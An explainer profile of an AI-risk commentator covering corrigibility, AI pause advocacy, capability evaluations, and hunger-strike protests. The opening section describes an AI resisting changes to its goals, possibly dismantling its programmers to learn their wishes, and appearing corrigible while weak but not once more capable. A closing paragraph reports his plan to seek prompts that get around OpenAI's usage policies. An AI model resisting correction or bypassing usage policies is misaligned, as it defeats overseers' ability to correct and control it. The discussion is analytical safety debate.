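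*Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article on the explainer site Arbital, describes why an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal: it would achieve less of the original goal afterwards. Making the AI uncertain about its goal doesn't necessarily help. If it believes that the right goal depends on what its programmers want, a very capable AI might take the programmers apart to learn everything about them, then go ahead without listening to them. The article calls for an AI that sees itself as its programmers see it, as unfinished and possibly containing mistakes it can't detect. One candidate for a simple principle is that the AI should think as the "internal conjugate" of the people building it, meaning roughly that it should share their view of it as a project they are still correcting.

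Elverlin doesn't quote his prompt, but it was probably this principle or something close to it. It didn't seem to work. GPT-4 interpreted it as an instruction to look for design errors and shortcomings in itself, and when he asked how its reasoning had changed, it didn't claim to be more corrigible. Looking for its own errors doesn't make an AI corrigible, because it can still refuse to let people correct the ones it misses.

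A test this informal shows little more than that GPT-4 misunderstood this prompt. Asking a model about its reasoning is also a poor way to measure corrigibility, since a model could claim to accept correction and then resist it, or accept it without saying so. A better test would give the model a task, interrupt it and see whether it stopped. Any result, good or bad, might not last. Elverlin had already found that a bad result from GPT-3 didn't, and according to Arbital, an AI that seems corrigible while it is less capable than people could behave very differently once it is more intelligent.

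## Which strategies does he support, and which does he think futile?

Elverlin thinks people should slow AI down, and he has defended the activists who campaign for a halt. He has much less faith in the tests and voluntary policies that many AI safety researchers work on.

### Pausing AI

In August 2025, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* asked LessWrong users to vote on about twenty policies, ranging from subsidies for superintelligence to never building AGI. Elverlin complained that some of the options were ambiguous. He considered SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, a step in the right direction, but thought this kind of regulation was insufficient, so he didn't know whether to agree or disagree with it. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down.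 It would still have let companies build more powerful models, so someone who expects those models to kill everyone would naturally want stricter regulation.

Another commenter then gave the harder example of someone who thinks AI should have been paused five years ago, and so can't easily say whether they agree with pausing it "if there is mass unemployment". The same commenter compared company safety policies to arguing over how many centimetres from the edge of a cliff to stop. The poll's author mixed up the two commenters in a reply, and the second one corrected the mistake. Both remarks fit Elverlin's views, but he doesn't seem to have made either.

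His general position is common on these forums. Among the roughly 30 people who voted on LessWrong, the most popular option was an immediate pause, provided it was global. Hardly anyone wanted one country to pause alone, and most opposed the option of never building AGI. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025) collected 39 votes on a similar list on the EA Forum. About 26% favoured some form of pause now, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached. Both samples are small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to vote.

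### What five years might achieve

In November 2024, Elverlin said he believed that a five-year delay to AI would cut existential risk by about ten percentage points. He was replying to Matthew Barnett on *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (Eevee, 2024), an EA Forum post asking for objections to PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause. Barnett expects AI to be overwhelmingly positive and would like its benefits to arrive sooner. He would reject a five-year delay that cut the risk by only 0.001 percentage points. He would seriously consider supporting PauseAI if the reduction were around ten points, but he found such a large effect implausible. Elverlin added that the thread probably wasn't the best place to argue about it.

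The number was originally Barnett's. Elverlin agreed that it was about right but didn't work it out himself. He also didn't say what would make the world safer during those five years, though presumably alignment researchers would make progress or governments would agree on rules.

Elverlin's ten-point reduction in risk would save an expected 820 million people alive today, or around 450,000 for each day of delay. Barnett's 0.001-point reduction would save an expected 82,000 in total. Even if AGI could have prevented every death during the five years, the delay would break even by cutting the risk about 3.7 points, well below Elverlin's ten.

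Elverlin estimates that delaying AI is worthwhile for people who are already alive, so his case doesn't depend on future generations. Critics often assume that the case for delay does. *The standard case for delaying AI* describes a common argument that even a tiny cut in risk outweighs almost anything else, because an enormous number of people might live later. In an early paper on this idea, Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Barnett thinks people shouldn't take such numbers literally.

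*The indispensability of longtermism in AI safety* uses the 70-year delay that Elverlin had called "extremely niche" as an example. The delay would cut the risk from 10% to 5% and save 410 million expected lives, but about 4.2 billion people would die while waiting. The example was meant to show that only someone who cares a great deal about future people could justify that trade. When Elverlin challenged the probabilities, the author replied that they were only illustrative.

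A pause is also harder to justify when the starting risk is lower. *AI pause can be the best course of action* defends a pause even if the risk of ruin is "only" 5%. If we counted only people alive now and again assumed AGI could prevent every death, a five-year pause would have to remove nearly three quarters of that 5% to break even. A pause is much easier to defend if it is shorter, or if we give some weight to future generations.

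### Objections to a pause

Other existential risks continue during a delay. Denkenberger gives an example in which the existential risk is 0.1% a year from non-AI causes and 10% from AI if it is developed now. A ten-year delay would add one percentage point of risk from other causes, so it makes sense only if it lowers the risk from AI below 9%. By the same method, a five-year delay would add half a point, which is small compared with Elverlin's ten points.

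Denkenberger also worries that a pause could become permanent, that AI could be more dangerous when development resumes, or that the world might get only one chance to pause and use it too early. The last worry is the most serious for Elverlin, because an early pause would come before researchers could study the models that are actually dangerous. *Stop AI now* replies that a company may no longer be able to stop once it discovers it has built a dangerous model. Waiting for the ideal moment is a poor plan if nobody will recognise it or be able to act on it by then.

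David T, another commenter in Eevee's thread, thought PauseAI hadn't clearly defined what it wanted to stop. He argued that a ban on models "more powerful than GPT-4" could push companies towards riskier methods that need less computing power, or hand the lead to countries outside the agreement. He also didn't see how anyone would learn enough to lift the ban without new models to study. Another commenter, Pato, answered that all the big companies were trying to build agents that could replace workers, and that the world was safer the further it stayed from such agents. That is a fair reason to care about scale, but it doesn't address the risk that companies would switch methods. A pause would need to cover more efficient methods as well as large training runs, which would make it harder to enforce and give whoever enforced it a lot of power.

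Marcus Abramovitch argued that ordinary regulation would also slow AI down, with extra benefits such as mandatory testing and better security. Greg Colbourn replied that none of those rules matter unless companies have to pause when a model crosses a red line. Elverlin probably called SB 1047 insufficient for a similar reason.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die fairly soon anyway. Everyone alive today is in a similar position, since nobody yet survives ageing. The comparison explains well why some people would accept a substantial risk. But a patient consents to surgery, and Elverlin objects to gambling with everyone's lives partly because he thinks nobody has the right to do it unilaterally.

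### PauseAI's chances

PauseAI is best known for its protests, though its volunteers also write to and meet politicians. David T's other objection was that it had the usual weaknesses of a lobbying group: it is hard to persuade governments to act against economic growth, nobody knows what an extra dollar achieves, and the other side has more money. Elverlin conceded nearly all of this but thought the potential impact was so high that it easily made up for "limited tractability".

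PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Assume, for illustration, that a year of its work raises the chance of a worldwide five-year pause by one in a million. On Elverlin's estimate of what the pause would achieve, that work would save 820 expected lives at about £120 each, whereas good global health charities need several thousand dollars to save a life. On Barnett's figure of 0.001 points, it would save less than a tenth of one expected life.

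The calculation also depends on whether PauseAI helps at all. Because the potential impact is so large, a small chance of backfiring matters as much as a small chance of success. If PauseAI's protests lowered the chance of a pause by one in a million, the expected result would be 820 deaths. David T replied to Elverlin that protests can turn people against a cause or provoke a richer opponent, and that the incoming US administration was extremely hostile to warnings of doom. He added that a donor should still choose another group if it could do more for the same goal.

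Some evidence suggests that the effect is positive. Michael Dickens, who planned to donate to PauseAI, had listed the weakness of the research on protests as a reason not to donate. After reviewing the best studies he could find, he wrote in June 2025 that he had become more confident that peaceful protests work, and that PauseAI's tactics were consistent with those in the studies. This doesn't show that protests can produce an international treaty, a much larger goal than most movements have had.

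A critic thought the money would be better spent on two people with experience and contacts in Washington than on PauseAI. Elverlin replied that a group of such people "would certainly be welcome" and might well be more effective. Colbourn thought the difficulty was finding experienced people who would go all out for a pause.

Elverlin also disputed Abramovitch's claim that PauseAI's protesters call the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic evil, pointing out that the video Abramovitch offered as evidence didn't show this. Abramovitch conceded that he might have misremembered, since the protesters had called company leaders "reckless".

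Elverlin thought almost all the criticism in the thread came from people who disagreed with PauseAI about AI. He compared them to people who doubt that shrimp can suffer, who he said have a strong argument against the Shrimp Welfare Project, but one that doesn't belong in a discussion of whether that charity is effective. Another commenter, PabloAMC, answered a similar complaint by pointing out that a donor needs to believe both that a pause is desirable and that PauseAI can help bring one about. The critics' disagreement is also a problem for Elverlin's defence, because he justifies the low odds of success by the size of the benefit, which most of the critics dispute.

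### Evaluations and safety frameworks

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy offered between $200,000 and $5 million per project for better tests of dangerous AI capabilities. Its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* gave three reasons. First, many proposals for governing AI depend on knowing what a model can do. Under "if-then commitments", for example, a company promises to act, perhaps by pausing training, if its model shows a certain ability. Second, disagreements about risk often come down to disagreements about capabilities. Third, benchmarks were becoming obsolete so quickly that nobody had a clear understanding of what the leading models could do.

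Elverlin rejected all three. He called evaluations a "key input to ineffective governance". He described the companies' safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to the dangerous abilities a model shows, as "safety-washing" and "roadmaps towards an unsurvivable future". He considered the disagreements about risk "performative" and asked for published examples of substantial ones. He also wrote that nobody could draw a decision-relevant conclusion from tests like Cybench, which uses tasks from hacking competitions, or RE-Bench, which compares AI with human experts on machine-learning research.

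The announcement's author partly conceded the first point, replying that companies weren't the main audience and that voluntary frameworks shouldn't decide how companies deploy AI in the long term. On the second, the author supplied two sources and wrote that many sceptics sincerely hold their beliefs. The two tests were imperfect but gave some evidence that governments could use about threats from cyberattacks and from AI that does AI research.

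Elverlin's second point is his weakest, and his own startup is a counterexample. He had suspected that language models were generally unable to reason strategically, but he dropped the theory after trying GPT-4. Testing a model helped settle a disagreement about capabilities that had large consequences for risk. He had also seen evaluations as one possible use of the startup's work, though he may have become more sceptical since.

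The funder shared some of his doubts about the tests. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the full request from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), concedes that Cybench measures only a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and doesn't test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown flaws in software. The foundation wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could do serious harm.

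Better tests would still have limits. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testers can show that a model has an ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, because a better prompt or more training might bring it out. This is a serious problem for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) that rely on a model being too weak to cause a catastrophe. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, object to answering each failed benchmark with a better one. They cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that testing before release had become increasingly sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped.

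Elverlin's objection would apply even if the tests were excellent. He already thinks companies should slow down, so a low score wouldn't reassure him and a high score would only confirm what he expects. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US similarly argues that most updates to forecasts don't matter to someone whose plan is good either way. That is reasonable for a campaigner who has made up their mind, but an undecided government could still learn something from a test, and Elverlin needs governments to change their minds if he wants a pause.

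It is less clear whether test results change minds. A contributor to *I do admit, it’s not obvious developing this is helping?* despairs that benchmarks don't convince policymakers "at all". Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluations have succeeded politically partly because they seem scientifically neutral and place little burden on industry. Elverlin might well see the light burden as the problem, since it makes evaluations unlikely to slow companies down.

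Companies have acted on test results, though. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger safeguards against misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make, for example, biological weapons. This is evidence against the broad claim that evaluations lead to no decisions, although Elverlin's remark was about tests like Cybench and RE-Bench. The release fits his account of the frameworks better. Anthropic wrote the threshold and could change it, did much of the testing, decided how to respond to the results, and released the model anyway.

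*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* concludes, much as Elverlin does, that a flagship project of the AI safety community ended up helping the companies it was meant to check. A commenter replied that outside testing organisations make it easier to pass laws, because a legislature only has to make an existing voluntary practice compulsory. California has since done something like this with the frameworks. SB 53, a law passed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, but lets each company decide what to promise. If Elverlin is right that the promises are inadequate, enforcing them won't help much.

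He advertised the *Danish AI Safety Conference*, whose programme listed evaluations alongside alignment and interpretability as a branch of technical research. This is compatible with his criticism, because researchers can learn a lot from testing models even if governments shouldn't rely on the results. A conference for the whole Danish field would also have to include subjects he considers less promising.

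### Hunger strikes

In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Wilkins reported in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* that Reichstadter accused AI companies of consciously endangering his life and his family's. Another striker, outside Google DeepMind, asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that the company would halt development if all the other major companies agreed to do the same.

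Elverlin responded by calling a hunger strike a "symmetrical tool", because it works equally well whether or not AI is going to destroy the world. He imagined that people with a fatal disease that superintelligence could cure might stage a larger hunger strike in favour of building it. Argument is asymmetric, because it is easier to make a persuasive case for something true. The distinction probably comes from Scott Alexander, who has used it to defend reasoned debate. Elverlin accepted that strong feeling has some connection with the truth about AI risk but called it a very noisy signal. He thought the strikers' attempt to inform AI company employees was slightly asymmetric, but expected most of the effect to be on the general public.

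One user replied that a hunger strike shows conviction that is hard to fake. Many people suspect that warnings about AI are hype, and a person who stops eating is probably not exaggerating for profit. The user admitted that strikers can be sincere and deluded, so they still need good arguments once people are paying attention. On *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, one commenter asked why a company would give in to a striker who didn't intend to fast to death, and another answered that the suffering would make people wonder about the reasons for it.

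The reply about conviction is right that a strike is good evidence that the striker believes the danger is real. But a few people would probably believe this strongly enough to strike even if AI were safe, so a strike is weak evidence of the danger itself. Elverlin had also sent a costly signal in early 2021, when he bought 20 shares in the retailer GameStop during an online campaign to drive up the price. He expected to lose money, and bought the shares as "a hard-to-fake signal about willingness to coordinate".

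He didn't say that people should avoid symmetrical tools. That would have been awkward because he had defended PauseAI, whose marches would work equally well if AI were safe.

### The conduct of AI companies

Elverlin thinks the leading AI companies are acting wrongly as well as dangerously. Responding to a fictional scenario about AI, he welcomed cultural works that create "common knowledge that the AGI labs are behaving strongly unethically". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too, which makes it easier for people to object together. He doesn't explain the charge in detail, but it presumably rests on his view that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives.

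Elverlin seems troubled that the Anthropic developer who put P(doom) at 50% worked on making AI more capable and, as far as Elverlin could tell, hadn't thought much about safety. He recalled politely asking for the man's views, and perhaps also how the man thought his work would affect existential risk. He called the story "a single data point", which is too little to judge a company by.

He went furthest in a quick take about OpenAI, announcing that he would look for prompts that got around its usage policies. He ruled out anything illegal and said he wouldn't use the output for its own sake. He justified this with the moral categories of *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which characters can be lawful or chaotic and good or evil. He normally considered himself "Lawful Good", but thought such a character could reject rules set by a "Lawful Evil" entity, especially if he said so openly beforehand.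 He would not flood GPT-4 with requests to knock it offline, or encourage anyone else to, but he wouldn't condemn a person who did.
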